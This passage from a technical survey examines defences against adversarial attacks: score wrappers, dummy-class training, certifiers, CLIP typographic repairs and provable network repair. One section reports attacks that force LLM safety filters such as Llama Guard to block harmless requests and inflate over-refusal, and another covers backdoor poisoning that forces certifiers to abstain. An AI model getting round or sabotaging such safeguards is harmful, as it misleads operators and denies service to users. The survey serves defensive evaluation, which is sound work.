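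Square Attack nevertheless succeeded on only 30.71% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 99.38%, and its successes took 11 queries on average. It seems to have succeeded almost immediately or not at all. This pattern looks more like the effect of the flat score in the two-class example than that of a tilted direction.

### The three wrappers compared

In the same CIFAR-10 test, with 1,000 queries per image, Square Attack succeeded on 43.41% of images with AAA-sine and 47.31% with Random Logit Scaling. Both rates were higher than with Gradient Confusion. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, however, the attack succeeded less often with AAA-sine (26.74% of images) than with Gradient Confusion (33.83%).

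Javeri and colleagues then ran two adapted versions of Square Attack on that transformer, using 1,000 images.

| Wrapper | Averaging 10 queries per step | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random Logit Scaling (0.5 to 10) | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

They rank the wrappers by the last column, which puts their own, Gradient Confusion, first. But ordinary Square Attack reached 33.83% against it, more than either adapted version did. If the wrappers are compared by their worst results, Gradient Confusion's lead over Random Logit Scaling shrinks to about two percentage points.

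The query limit also matters, because averaging ten queries per step leaves only 100 steps out of 1,000 queries, and Pendulum's successful attacks on AAA-sine needed nearly 3,000 queries on average when the limit was 10,000. Averaging doesn't help against AAA or Gradient Confusion, because both return the same answer every time an input is repeated. Both adapted attacks were designed for other kinds of defence, so nobody has yet shown how well Gradient Confusion resists an attack designed for it.

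### Attackers who ignore the scores

Fu and colleagues say their wrapper "neither helps nor harms defense" against an attacker who uses only labels. Transfer attacks also still work, and an attacker who has the weights can remove the wrapper.

Most designers of these wrappers acknowledge that the protection is limited. Chen and colleagues call AAA "not applicable to avoiding transfer-based attacks and decision-based query attacks". They add that it would raise the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, a standard test, "in an undesirable manner", meaning that the model would appear more robust than it is. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough repeated queries "can potentially eliminate the effect of the randomness" in Random Logit Scaling. Javeri and colleagues discuss only one limitation, the extra computing time.

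AAA is also less effective against attacks that combine substitute networks with queries. QueryNet, which trains substitutes on the target's outputs, reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 49.63% after 2,500 queries, about 31 points below its accuracy under Square Attack.

The designers reply that real attackers prefer score-based attacks because they need dozens of queries where label-only attacks need thousands, so forcing them to use more queries is still useful. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 0.31%, while a label-only attack called RamBo left it at 94.10%. Dashtbani and colleagues add that a longer attack is easier to detect.

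This is a fair argument for a service that charges for queries or limits them, but RamBo's result probably overstates the benefit. With 1,000 queries and a smaller perturbation budget, the label-only HopSkipJump succeeded on about 70% of CIFAR-10 images, more than twice Square Attack's success rate against Gradient Confusion. The networks were different, but an attacker facing a good wrapper would probably do better to switch to a label-only attack than to keep using the scores.

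The label-only attack therefore limits how much harder a wrapper can make an attack. An owner could reach the same limit by returning no scores, so whether a wrapper is worth using depends on how useful the altered scores are to honest users.

### What happens to confidence

Some users need only the label. Others act on the confidence, for instance a hospital that accepts a diagnosis only when the model is sure of it, or a monitoring system that treats a small difference between the top two classes as a sign of unfamiliar input. These users need calibrated scores, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

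$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. The table combines this error, which Dashtbani and colleagues measured on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the average change in the scores, which Javeri and colleagues measured on 1,000 ImageNet images. The change is the sum of the absolute differences over all classes, so its maximum is 2.

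| Wrapper | Calibration error | Average score change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68% | 0 |
| AAA-sine | 2.20% | 0.28 |
| Random Logit Scaling (0.5 to 10) | 4.01% | 0.33 |
| Gradient Confusion | not measured | 0.58 |

Gradient Confusion moves an average of 29 percentage points of probability per image from some classes to others, so the absolute changes sum to 0.58. This exceeds the limit of 0.5 in its optimisation, presumably because of the rescaling afterwards.

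AAA improves calibration, but the improvement may come from the fitted constant, which an owner could use without the rest of the wrapper. A low average error can also hide wrong confidence levels on individual images. For example, if a two-class model has score gaps of 5 and 2 on two images, the linear version changes them to 1 and 4, so the image that should get 99% confidence gets 73%, and the one that should get 88% gets 98%. At its default weight, the calibration term is too weak to prevent this swap. A hospital that sends its least certain cases to a doctor would send the wrong one. None of these papers measured how well the altered scores rank images by certainty.

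Random Logit Scaling has a similar effect on fixed thresholds. Suppose the hospital accepts any answer with at least 90% confidence. An image that the bare model rates at 88% always goes to a doctor. With random scaling factors from 0.5 to 10, the reported confidence for the same image passes 90% on about 94% of queries.

An attacker can benefit from this without using the scores to search. Adversarial images often lie just across the decision boundary, where the bare model has little confidence in its wrong answer, say 52%. A service that refers every image with a confidence below 99% to a person would catch such an image. With factors from 0.5 to 1,000, the wrapper reports a confidence of at least 99% on about 95% of queries for that image, and the service then accepts the wrong label. This is a new weakness in the service, even though the classifier makes the same mistake without the wrapper.

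## Added outputs: dummy classes and the option to abstain

Some repairs give a classifier an additional output, such as an extra class for suspicious images or the option to abstain. This changes what an attacker has to achieve, because the system may correct a wrong raw output or withhold a right one. An attack written for the original set of outputs can therefore miss most of the repaired model's weaknesses.

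### A dummy partner for every class

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, propose a defence called DUCAT, which doubles the classifier's last layer. Each of the $K$ real classes gets a dummy class as a partner, so a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes also has the outputs "dummy cat", "dummy dog" and "dummy fox". The dummy classes are there to catch adversarial images. Let $g$ be the number of the output with the highest logit, from 1 to $2K$. The system then returns

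$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g \le K \\ g - K & \text{if } g > K \end{cases}$$

so an image that lands in "dummy cat" comes back as "cat".

Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For more than 80% of test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed, and up to 40% of the adversarial images fooled every network. They concluded that requiring the same output for a clean image and its adversarial version is too strict.

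DUCAT therefore labels a clean cat 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", and an attacked cat 100% "dummy cat". When Wang and colleagues instead labelled clean cats 100% "cat", the network did extremely well against the ten-step PGD used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack.

An owner can add DUCAT to an adversarially trained network by fine-tuning. Even in the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the first 105 of 130 passes through the data were ordinary adversarial training. On a ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, DUCAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. It also raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81%, whereas most defences lower it.

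### Two conditions for a successful attack

An ordinary untargeted attack on an image of class $y$ succeeds once the margin $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$ falls below zero. With dummy classes, that is not enough to cause an error. Some output outside the pair must beat both of its members:

$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose an attack targets a classifier with three real classes, using a photograph of a cat, which is class 1. The table shows two possible results, with the logits in the order cat, dog, fox, dummy cat, dummy dog, dummy fox.

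| Logits | Ordinary margin | Margin that counts | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.5, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | cat (correct) |
| 1.5, 3, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 | dog (wrong) |

Both results satisfy the ordinary condition, but only the second is an error. The harmless result has the lower ordinary margin, so a search that minimises this margin would return "dummy cat" rather than "dog".

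### Attacking both members of the pair

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack that pushes down the true class and its dummy partner together. It increases the loss

$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(\tilde z,\, y+K)$$

$$\text{with}\qquad \tilde z = \frac{z}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

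CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the named output falls. The two highest logits are $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$, and dividing by the gap between them limits the effect of rounding errors on the gradient. The weight $\alpha$ determines which member of the pair gets more emphasis, and $c$ sets how sharply the emphasis shifts.

In the first row of the table, with $c = 2$, the weight on "cat" is about 0.02, so nearly all the weight is on lowering "dummy cat". Once the two logits are equal, each gets half the weight. On one of the tested networks, setting $c$ to about 2 worked best, and switching almost abruptly between the two logits worked less well.

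The basic version of DAWA takes 100 steps. An extended version takes 1,000 and also targets specific wrong classes. The table shows robust accuracy, always with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The figures without DUCAT come from Wang and colleagues, and the DAWA figures come from Yu and colleagues.

| Dataset and training method | Without DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, DAWA | With DUCAT, extended DAWA |
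|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency training | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency training | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

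AutoAttack overstated the robustness of the repaired networks by 10 to 29 points. On the first network, DAWA surpassed AutoAttack's final result after three steps. Yu and colleagues left out a fourth training method, TRADES, which DUCAT had improved by only half a point on CIFAR-10.

A chart in the same paper gives different figures for the first network: 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under DAWA and 26.42% under the extended version. The paper does not explain the difference. The clean, PGD and AutoAttack results in its table match the ones Wang and colleagues published, so Yu's team may have copied those columns and measured the chart's figures themselves. The drop from AutoAttack to extended DAWA is about 30 percentage points in both the table and the chart.

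More seriously, the network with DUCAT is less robust than the one trained without it in all six rows, by 7 to 17 points. Neither paper makes this comparison, and it is not a strict before-and-after test, because the networks were trained separately and evaluated with different attacks. But attacks stronger than AutoAttack have usually lowered the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks by a point or less, so missed adversarial examples are unlikely to explain a gap this large. DUCAT therefore probably created new weaknesses.

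The likely cause is the training. Ordinary adversarial training takes cat images that have been altered towards "dog" and teaches the network to label them "cat". Once a "dummy cat" class exists, the training attack can succeed by moving the image into that class instead, so the network gets less training against changes towards "dog".

### Why AutoAttack's targeted searches missed the errors

Yu and colleagues say AutoAttack misses these errors because all of its component attacks share the wrong objective. They do not separately discuss its targeted searches, which might have been expected to find the errors, so any fuller explanation is an inference from how AutoAttack works.

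The order of the attacks may be the cause. If the testers ran AutoAttack on all 20 outputs and mapped the dummy classes back to real ones only when counting errors, AutoAttack would have treated an image as broken once it reached its own dummy class, and would not have run the targeted searches on it.

Images that did reach that stage had a second advantage, because AutoAttack's shortlist of nine classes no longer covered every wrong output. A normal CIFAR-10 network has only nine wrong classes, but a network with DUCAT has 19 outputs besides the true class. The image's own dummy class probably takes one of the nine places, leaving eight for the other 18.

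Even with the right target, a search can fail if it only raises the logit for "dog" relative to the logit for "cat", as MultiTargeted does. The "dog" logit can exceed the "cat" logit while the "dummy cat" logit stays above both.

To help separate these explanations, a tester could merge each pair of logits into one by taking the higher value, then run AutoAttack on the ten merged logits. Yu and colleagues do not report this test.

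Wang and colleagues had tried targeted attacks themselves, using ten steps of PGD and a random target for each image. Averaged over four training methods, accuracy was 72.61% without DUCAT and 72.54% with it, so the eight-point gain under untargeted PGD disappeared. They found this reassuring because untargeted attacks still did more damage. However, random targets make an attack look weak, and some methods did worse than the average. With PGD training, the targeted attack lowered accuracy by 9.9 points without DUCAT and by 18.6 points with it. The pattern was nearly the same with consistency training. DUCAT had seemed to help these two methods most.

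They also assumed that the attacker has the weights but does not know which dummy class belongs to which real class, because the mapping is not part of the network and the owner can shuffle the pairs. They concede that an attacker could work out the pairs by querying the system. This should be very easy, because DUCAT trains the network to assign 25% probability to "dummy cat" for a clean photograph of a cat. The second-highest output for a few clean photographs of each class would probably reveal the whole mapping.

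### Certifiers that decline to answer

An owner can also add a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within the perturbation budget would alter the prediction. Certifiers commonly calculate a lower and an upper limit for each logit over all allowed changes. If the lower limit for "cat" is 1.6 and no other class has an upper limit above 1.4, the prediction is certified. If the upper limit for "dog" is 1.7 instead, the system abstains and passes the image to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler model. The limits are cautious, so the system sometimes abstains even when no allowed change could alter the prediction.

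A sound certifier never certifies a prediction that an allowed change could alter, but an attacker can try to make it abstain instead. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies an attacker who supplies the trained network or slips examples into the owner's training data. The network behaves normally until an image carries a particular mark, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, and the certifier can then no longer prove the prediction robust.

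In one experiment with handwritten digits and an ℓ∞ budget of about 5/255, adding 1% poisoned data cut the share of marked images the certifier could certify from 88.3% to 3.5%. Another experiment with the same settings gave 15.6%. Accuracy on unmarked digits stayed above 98%, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. On traffic signs, with a smaller budget and a network trained for certification, the certifiable share fell from 83.0% to 40.8%.

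In the results, the largest drop from poisoning 1% of the data is about 85 points. The abstract attributes a drop of up to 95 points to this attack, but in the results that figure is for an attacker who controls the whole training process.

That 95-point case is also the best evidence that a certifier can add a new weakness. Lorenz and colleagues trained the network to keep labelling marked digits correctly, which it did 98.6% of the time, so the mark would do almost no harm without the certifier. Once the certifier was added, the system abstained on every marked image at the largest budget tested. A classifier that always answers cannot fail in this way, so the original system did not have this weakness.

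The poisoning results are less clear-cut. Poisoned networks with ordinary training classified only about 29% of marked digits correctly, so most answers would have been wrong without a certifier. Abstaining here replaced wrong answers with no answer, which is often a less serious failure.

A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified. At the largest budget, a poisoned network trained for certification still obtained certificates for 93.6% of marked digits, although such networks classified only 8.8% of those digits correctly on average.

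#### Forcing abstention without access to training

Lorenz and colleagues considered only attackers who interfere with training, but the definition of a certificate allows a simpler attack. Suppose the system certifies a photograph for every change up to a budget ε. An attacker can alter the photograph by ε without changing its label. To certify the altered photograph, the system must show that the label also holds for every further change of up to ε. Those changes can reach images up to 2ε from the original, and if the label differs for any of them, the system abstains.

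A certificate for twice the budget would close this gap for an exact certifier, because every photograph within the attacker's reach would then be robust. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests on digits, networks with ordinary training obtained certificates for 87.5% of images at a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), but only 18.9% at 0.04. The remaining images have no guarantee against an attacker forcing the system to abstain. Networks trained for certification at the larger budget reached 95.7%, so the protection is achievable on digits. This protection does not extend to a planted mark, which can exceed any budget.

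### What the fallback has to carry

Forced abstention does harm only if the fallback is worse, slower or more expensive than the model. Lorenz and colleagues describe the two costs with simple formulas, in which $a$ is the share of inputs on which the system abstains:

$$u_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}} \qquad\qquad c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}$$

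Here $u$ is the quality of the answers and $c$ the cost per input.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 images an hour and abstains on 12% of ordinary images and 96% of marked ones. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per image, three or four reviewers are enough when no images are marked. When one image in five is marked, the service abstains on 28.8% of all images and needs eight reviewers. If it sends those images to a simpler model instead, with 80% accuracy against 98% for the main one, the same share of marked images lowers overall accuracy from 95.8% to 92.8%.

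Lorenz and colleagues therefore advise owners to build a fallback that can handle the full load, because owners can't tell from normal traffic how often an attacker can trigger it. They also want guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. Existing defences against planted marks offered little protection. Pruning three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, and two methods for detecting tampered networks found nothing.

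An owner also has to decide whether to block or allow an action when the check does not finish. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both choices on ten shopping tasks for a web-browsing agent whose safety filter an attacker had stalled. Blocking by default stopped 34 of 55 actions and cut the number of completed tasks from five to three, while allowing by default let 17 actions through unreviewed.

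### Safety filters that block harmless requests

Language-model services often put a separate filter in front of the model, and the filter's option to block a request is also an added output. Filters block some harmless requests even without an attacker. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), adding a filter called Jev cut the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised refusals of safe prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%. The filter itself caused 24 of those 27 refusals. Rates vary widely between filters and test sets. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a widely used filter from Meta, rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%.

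An attacker can push these rates far higher. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, made Llama Guard 3 block up to 98.9% of harmless requests with full access to the filter and up to 86.6% with queries alone. Across seven settings with full access, the first Llama Guard blocked an average of 75.5% and Llama Guard 3 blocked 93.2%, so the newer filter was easier to trigger.

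Filters that check images as well as text have the same problem. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless photographs within ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. Four filters flagged 70% to 86% of the altered photographs under realistic user requests. The attackers could also make a filter report an offence of their choice, such as violent crime, in 77% to 81% of attempts. Images made for one filter fooled the others less than 4% of the time, so a transfer attack would have missed the weakness almost entirely.

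Before the alterations, the filters flagged at most 0.4% of the same photographs. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that this is not a normal false-alarm rate, because Shi and colleagues had already removed photographs and requests that caused false alarms. Their figures measure what the attack adds, not how often the filters block honest users.

How many of the forced refusals are new depends on the model behind the filter, because many language models can refuse requests on their own. Zhang and colleagues made Vicuna, an open model without a separate filter, refuse up to 99.9% of harmless requests, so a filter could hardly add any more refusals. GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, refused at most 15.5% when they attacked it with queries alone. Putting Llama Guard 3 in front of GPT-4o would probably raise that figure to more than 80%, since a request that the filter blocks never reaches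 the model. Nobody in these studies attacked the same service with and without its filter, which would show how many of the forced refusals are new.

Repairing the filter can also make it worse at catching harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences on the filters they had attacked. The attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time, and the share of harmful requests that the filters caught fell below 30%.

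## Removed components and local patches

A network's owner can switch off a part that an attack is known to exploit, or patch the network for inputs known to fail and prove that the patch works for them. Both approaches aim for small side effects, but researchers have measured these effects mainly on ordinary inputs rather than under attack.

### Written words that mislead CLIP

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with text. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another does the same for a phrase. To classify a photograph, the system compares the photograph's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose vector is closest.

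CLIP's image vectors also reflect any words in the picture. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) shows a dog with a tag that says "mouse", and CLIP classifies the picture as a mouse. Across ten image collections, adding a wrong class name to each picture cut CLIP's average accuracy from 61.55% to 34.59%.

This targeted attack needs only a pen. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or scores, or even to query it, and the change is too large for an ordinary pixel budget. The attack also works on specialised models. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote false labels on photographs of skin lesions, which reduced a CLIP-based diagnostic model's accuracy on one collection from 84.1% to 62.1%.

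### Switching off attention heads

Dyslexify works on CLIP image encoders that are vision transformers. These divide the image into patches and keep a vector for each patch, plus one for a summary token, whose final vector represents the whole image. In every layer, several attention heads copy information from the patches into the summary token.

Hufe and colleagues first trained linear classifiers to recover the written word from the summary token at each layer. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end. Information about the object built up gradually, and this difference suggested that a few late attention heads carry the text.

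To find those heads, they added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by how much of its attention fell on the words:

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the weight that the head gives patch $t$ of photograph $x$ when it updates the summary token. If the patches form a 14-by-14 grid and the words fill the bottom two rows, a head that spreads its attention evenly adds 0.14 per photograph, while one that attends almost only to the text adds nearly 1.

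The algorithm then goes through the heads from the highest score down, without retraining the model. It mutes a head, by setting the head's contribution to the summary token to zero, if this raises accuracy on images with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row for which muting doesn't help.

The table shows results for five sizes of CLIP on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives accuracy on a separate test in which the model picks from a short list the word shown in an image.

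| Model | Heads muted | Images with misleading words | Ordinary images | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

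Muting lowers accuracy on ordinary images only slightly here. On two other collections, the largest drop was 1.74 points, for ViT-L on photographs of aircraft. On the skin lesions, muting restored accuracy under attack to 81.4%.

Hufe and colleagues also tried a cruder repair, running a text detector on each image and blurring any text it found. On the images with misleading words, this beat Dyslexify on all five models, by 2 to 11 points, and it changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 points. But the detector has to run on every image.

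Blurred words hide as much of the object as readable ones, so the 2 to 11 points are probably errors that readable words still cause after the heads are muted.

### A label-free search and a learned prefix

Dyslexify needs labelled images to decide which heads to mute. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this without labels. It breaks each head's output into many features, finds the images that activate each feature most, and measures how similar those images are. The images that most activate a cat feature resemble each other, while those that most activate a writing feature, such as product labels, watermarks and book covers, have little in common except text. In each of the later layers, the method mutes heads whose average similarity is at least one standard deviation below the layer's mean.

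A gated version mutes a selected head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images.

Defense-Prefix changes the phrases and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Azuma and Matsui train a single new word vector and insert it before every class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [prefix] dog". The training loss rewards correct answers on images with misleading words and penalises any change in the answers on ordinary images. On the smaller CLIP model they tested, the prefix raised accuracy from 46.82% to 64.52% on photographs with real written labels and from 34.59% to 44.20% on images with digitally added words. Average accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 61.55% to 60.91%, but accuracy on a collection of textures fell by almost four percentage points.

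Liu and colleagues compared the three defences on five CLIP models. The table shows average accuracy. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are collections of attacks, mostly words on sticky notes. The last column covers generated scenes with text such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks.

| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
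| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Label-free muting | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Label-free muting, gated | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

The label-free method is ahead overall, but Dyslexify's published results are better than those in this rerun. They average 72.2% on PAINT, which would put Dyslexify first on that dataset, although it has only 110 images. The overall average also doesn't show a 3.3-point loss in ordinary accuracy on the largest model, which gating reduced to 0.4 points.

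Choosing the right heads matters. When Liu and colleagues muted the same number of heads at random, the average change in accuracy on attacked images ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points.

### What muting leaves open

All of these tests used fixed sets of images prepared without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works. Hufe and colleagues say an adaptive attack is not feasible because the choice of written text has no gradient, but score-based and decision-based attacks don't need one.

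Liu and colleagues list several attacks that might get past their defence but that they did not test: handwriting, extreme warping, very low contrast, and text that acts through heads they didn't mute. They expect attacks with new wording or new fonts to fail, because scrambled letters led to nearly the same ranking of heads as real words on one model and a similar ranking on another. These rankings are evidence about how the heads respond, but they don't measure whether an attack succeeds.

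| Remaining problem | Measured or expected? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Listed as untested, but partly measured | Accuracy rose on sticky notes, which appear to be handwritten |
| Extreme warping | Expected only | None |
| Very low contrast | Expected only | None |
| Heads left unmuted | Expected; no attack aimed at them | Dyslexify trails blurring by 2 to 11 points |
| Models that use the patches as well as the summary token | Measured | Muting changed accuracy by −0.3 to +2.4 points in seven chat models |
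| Loss of the ability to read | Measured for Dyslexify, expected for the label-free method | Word recognition fell by 8 to 31 points |

The chat models in the table answer questions about images and receive the vectors of all the patches. Hufe and colleagues had warned that text could reach these models through the patch vectors, which Dyslexify leaves unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore silenced the selected heads for every patch, but the gains were still small. On one model, silencing randomly chosen heads worked about as well, except on the hardest questions.

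If warped or faint text still misleads a repaired model, the weakness most likely predates the repair, since the unrepaired model could also process that text through the heads that were later removed. Losing the ability to read is different, because the model then fails on inputs it used to handle. For example, a shop's system that told two otherwise identical bottles apart by their labels may confuse them after the repair, even with no attacker involved.

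An attacker could exploit this too. If a content filter uses CLIP to catch banned slogans in pictures, muting the heads that carry text would protect it against misleading stickers but also make it more likely to miss a slogan. None of these studies tested such a filter. Gating would probably not help, since a slogan should trigger the gate just as a sticker does. Defense-Prefix at least lets an owner leave out the prefix for tasks that depend on reading.

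### Repairs that come with a proof

Some repair methods start from a list of inputs that the network gets wrong and produce a network that provably gets them right. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) does this by changing the weights of one layer.

The difficulty is that a weight normally has two effects. In a network with ReLU activations, which output zero for any negative input, each pattern of active neurons corresponds to a region of inputs in which the network is a linear function. Changing a weight alters both the linear functions and the borders of the regions. Provable Repair separates the two by making two copies of the network. One copy, left unchanged, decides which neurons are active. The other computes the output, and only its weights change. The new output is then exactly

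$$N'(x) = N(x) + J_x\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the list of weight changes in the chosen layer and $J_x$ contains the effect of each change on each logit.

Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 0.6 on a photograph of a cat, and the layer has two weights. For "cat" to catch up, the changes to those weights, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, might have to satisfy $-0.6 + 2\Delta_1 + 0.5\Delta_2 \ge 0$. The smallest total change that does so is $\Delta_1 = 0.3$ and $\Delta_2 = 0$. A linear programming solver can find the smallest change that works for hundreds of photographs at once, or prove that no change to that layer will work.

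The method can also repair infinitely many inputs, such as every image on the line between a clean digit and a foggy version of it. Because the network is linear within each region, checking the corners of the regions that the line crosses is enough. The available tools could do this only for lines and planes, but the allowed perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image span 3,072 dimensions.

### Drawdown

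The proof does not extend to inputs outside the list. Sotoudeh and Thakur measure the damage there as drawdown, the accuracy lost on inputs that are neither part of the repair nor similar to it:

$$\text{drawdown} = \text{accuracy before repair} - \text{accuracy after repair}$$

They compared their method with fine-tuning, which simply continues training on the failed inputs.

| Task | What they repaired | Drawdown, Provable Repair | Drawdown, fine-tuning |
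|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in nine ImageNet classes | 100 to 752 images | 1.1 to 5.3 points | 8.2 to 15.4 points |
| Handwritten digits in fog | 10 to 100 lines | 1.3 to 5.9 points | 3.2 to 56.0 points |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 10 planes | 0 points | 11.9 points |

The digit row leaves out one fine-tuning run that never converged. The ImageNet figures for Provable Repair are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the layer with the lowest drawdown on the same test images.

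Drawdown is a net figure, so newly correct answers can offset new errors, as with average robust accuracy. The aircraft result is more informative because the original network was right on all 5,466 test points, so a drawdown of zero means that it stayed right on all of them. Fine-tuning made the network wrong on 650.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021), which proposes a rival method, reports worse results for Provable Repair on a related aircraft network. The tests covered 79 regions where the original network was provably correct throughout. Repairing the first layer made up to 8% of them incorrect, and repairing the last layer made 16% to 66% incorrect.

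Fu and Li also point out that the repaired function can jump at the border between two regions. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's small example, which has a single input, the repaired output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at one border. If an image lies next to such a jump, a tiny change to a pixel could change its label.

### Patches confined to one region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original network $f$ intact and adds a small patch network $h$ to its output. For each failed input, it finds the linear region $A$ that contains the input, then the smallest linear correction $p(x)$ that makes the output correct throughout $A$. A second component, $g(x)$, confines the correction to that region. It equals 1 inside $A$ and falls to 0 just outside. The two combine as

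$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p(x) + K g(x) - K\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\big)$$

where $K$ is at least as large as any correction $p$ could make. Inside the region, $g = 1$ and the formula reduces to $p(x)$. Where $g = 0$, both terms are zero and the network behaves as before. In between, the patch fades out without a jump. If $p$ and $K$ are both 0.3, the correction is 0.15 at the point where $g$ has fallen to one half.

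By the limited-side-effect theorem, if the patch fades out steeply enough, regions that don't touch the patched one keep exactly the same outputs, and a neighbouring region that met the stated requirement everywhere before the repair still meets it afterwards.

The measurements fit the theorem. REASSURE broke none of the 79 aircraft regions. In another test, Fu and Li repaired 10, 20, 50 and 100 misclassified digits from a test set of 10,000, and accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0% respectively. The repaired digits alone account for almost exactly these gains, so the patches seem to have had hardly any effect on the other digits.

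On larger networks, REASSURE places the patch at a later layer to keep the computation manageable. The guarantee then applies to the network's internal features, not to the images. In an ImageNet test with patches placed this way, accuracy fell from 83.1% to between 81.3% and 82.5%.

### Correct answers without robustness around them

The theorem protects correct answers, but an image can still be classified correctly after the repair and be easier to attack. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and labels everything above 0.3 "dog". It misclassifies a cat at 0.55, which lies in a linear region that runs from 0.50 to 0.62. REASSURE changes that whole region to "cat". A dog at 0.65 still gets the right label, so drawdown is zero, but the distance from that dog to the nearest input with a different label has fallen from 0.35 to 0.03.

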